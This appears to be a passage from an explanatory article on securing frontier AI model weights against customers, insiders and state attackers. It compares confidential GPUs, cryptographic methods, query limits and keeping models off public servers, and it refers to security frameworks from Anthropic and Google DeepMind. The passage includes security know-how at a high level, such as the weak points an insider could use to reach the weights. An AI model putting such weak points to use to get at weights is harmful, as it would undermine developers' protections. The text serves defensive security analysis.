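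Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work with Pattern Labs as a set of tools to improve the security of its weights and its users' data, but does not state that its models run this way. Anthropic rates its security on its own scale, and in May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 standard, which it designed mainly against non-state attackers such as criminal groups. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels as targets for models with particular dangerous capabilities. No major developer appears to have said publicly which RAND level its deployed models meet.

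*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts with about 70% confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. If the weights are readable only inside such a cloud, a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. This gives providers a commercial reason to pay for better weight security, but a single flaw could then expose both the weights and the queries.

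### What stops each thief

The choice between hardware and cryptography matters little for protecting weights from customers, as long as the developer avoids protocols that let the client interfere with the inner layers. Customers can still learn about the model from its answers. Developers can make exact extraction of a large model unrealistic by returning text without detailed scores, limiting each account's queries and looking for coordinated querying. These measures can only slow distillation, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful as training data.

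Confidential GPUs with attested key release are the only option that protects the weights from an insider while running a frontier model at a usable speed. They protect the serving machines well if the operator installs updates, keeps the key service out of any one person's control and removes other copies of the weights. A developer that skips the last two steps gains little, because an insider can get the weights through the key service or from another copy. Gazelle, Delphi and plain Slalom hide the customer's input but don't protect the weights from an insider.

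No published system protects a model's weights from a state attacker if the public can use the model over the internet. Confidential GPUs add an obstacle, and limits on outgoing data add another that still works if the chip's security fails. Splitting the weights into cryptographic shares held in different countries would force the attacker to break into several organisations, but a frontier model run this way would take far too long to answer. A developer that believes a model would be dangerous in a hostile state's hands can protect the weights better by keeping the model off public servers until the hardware improves.
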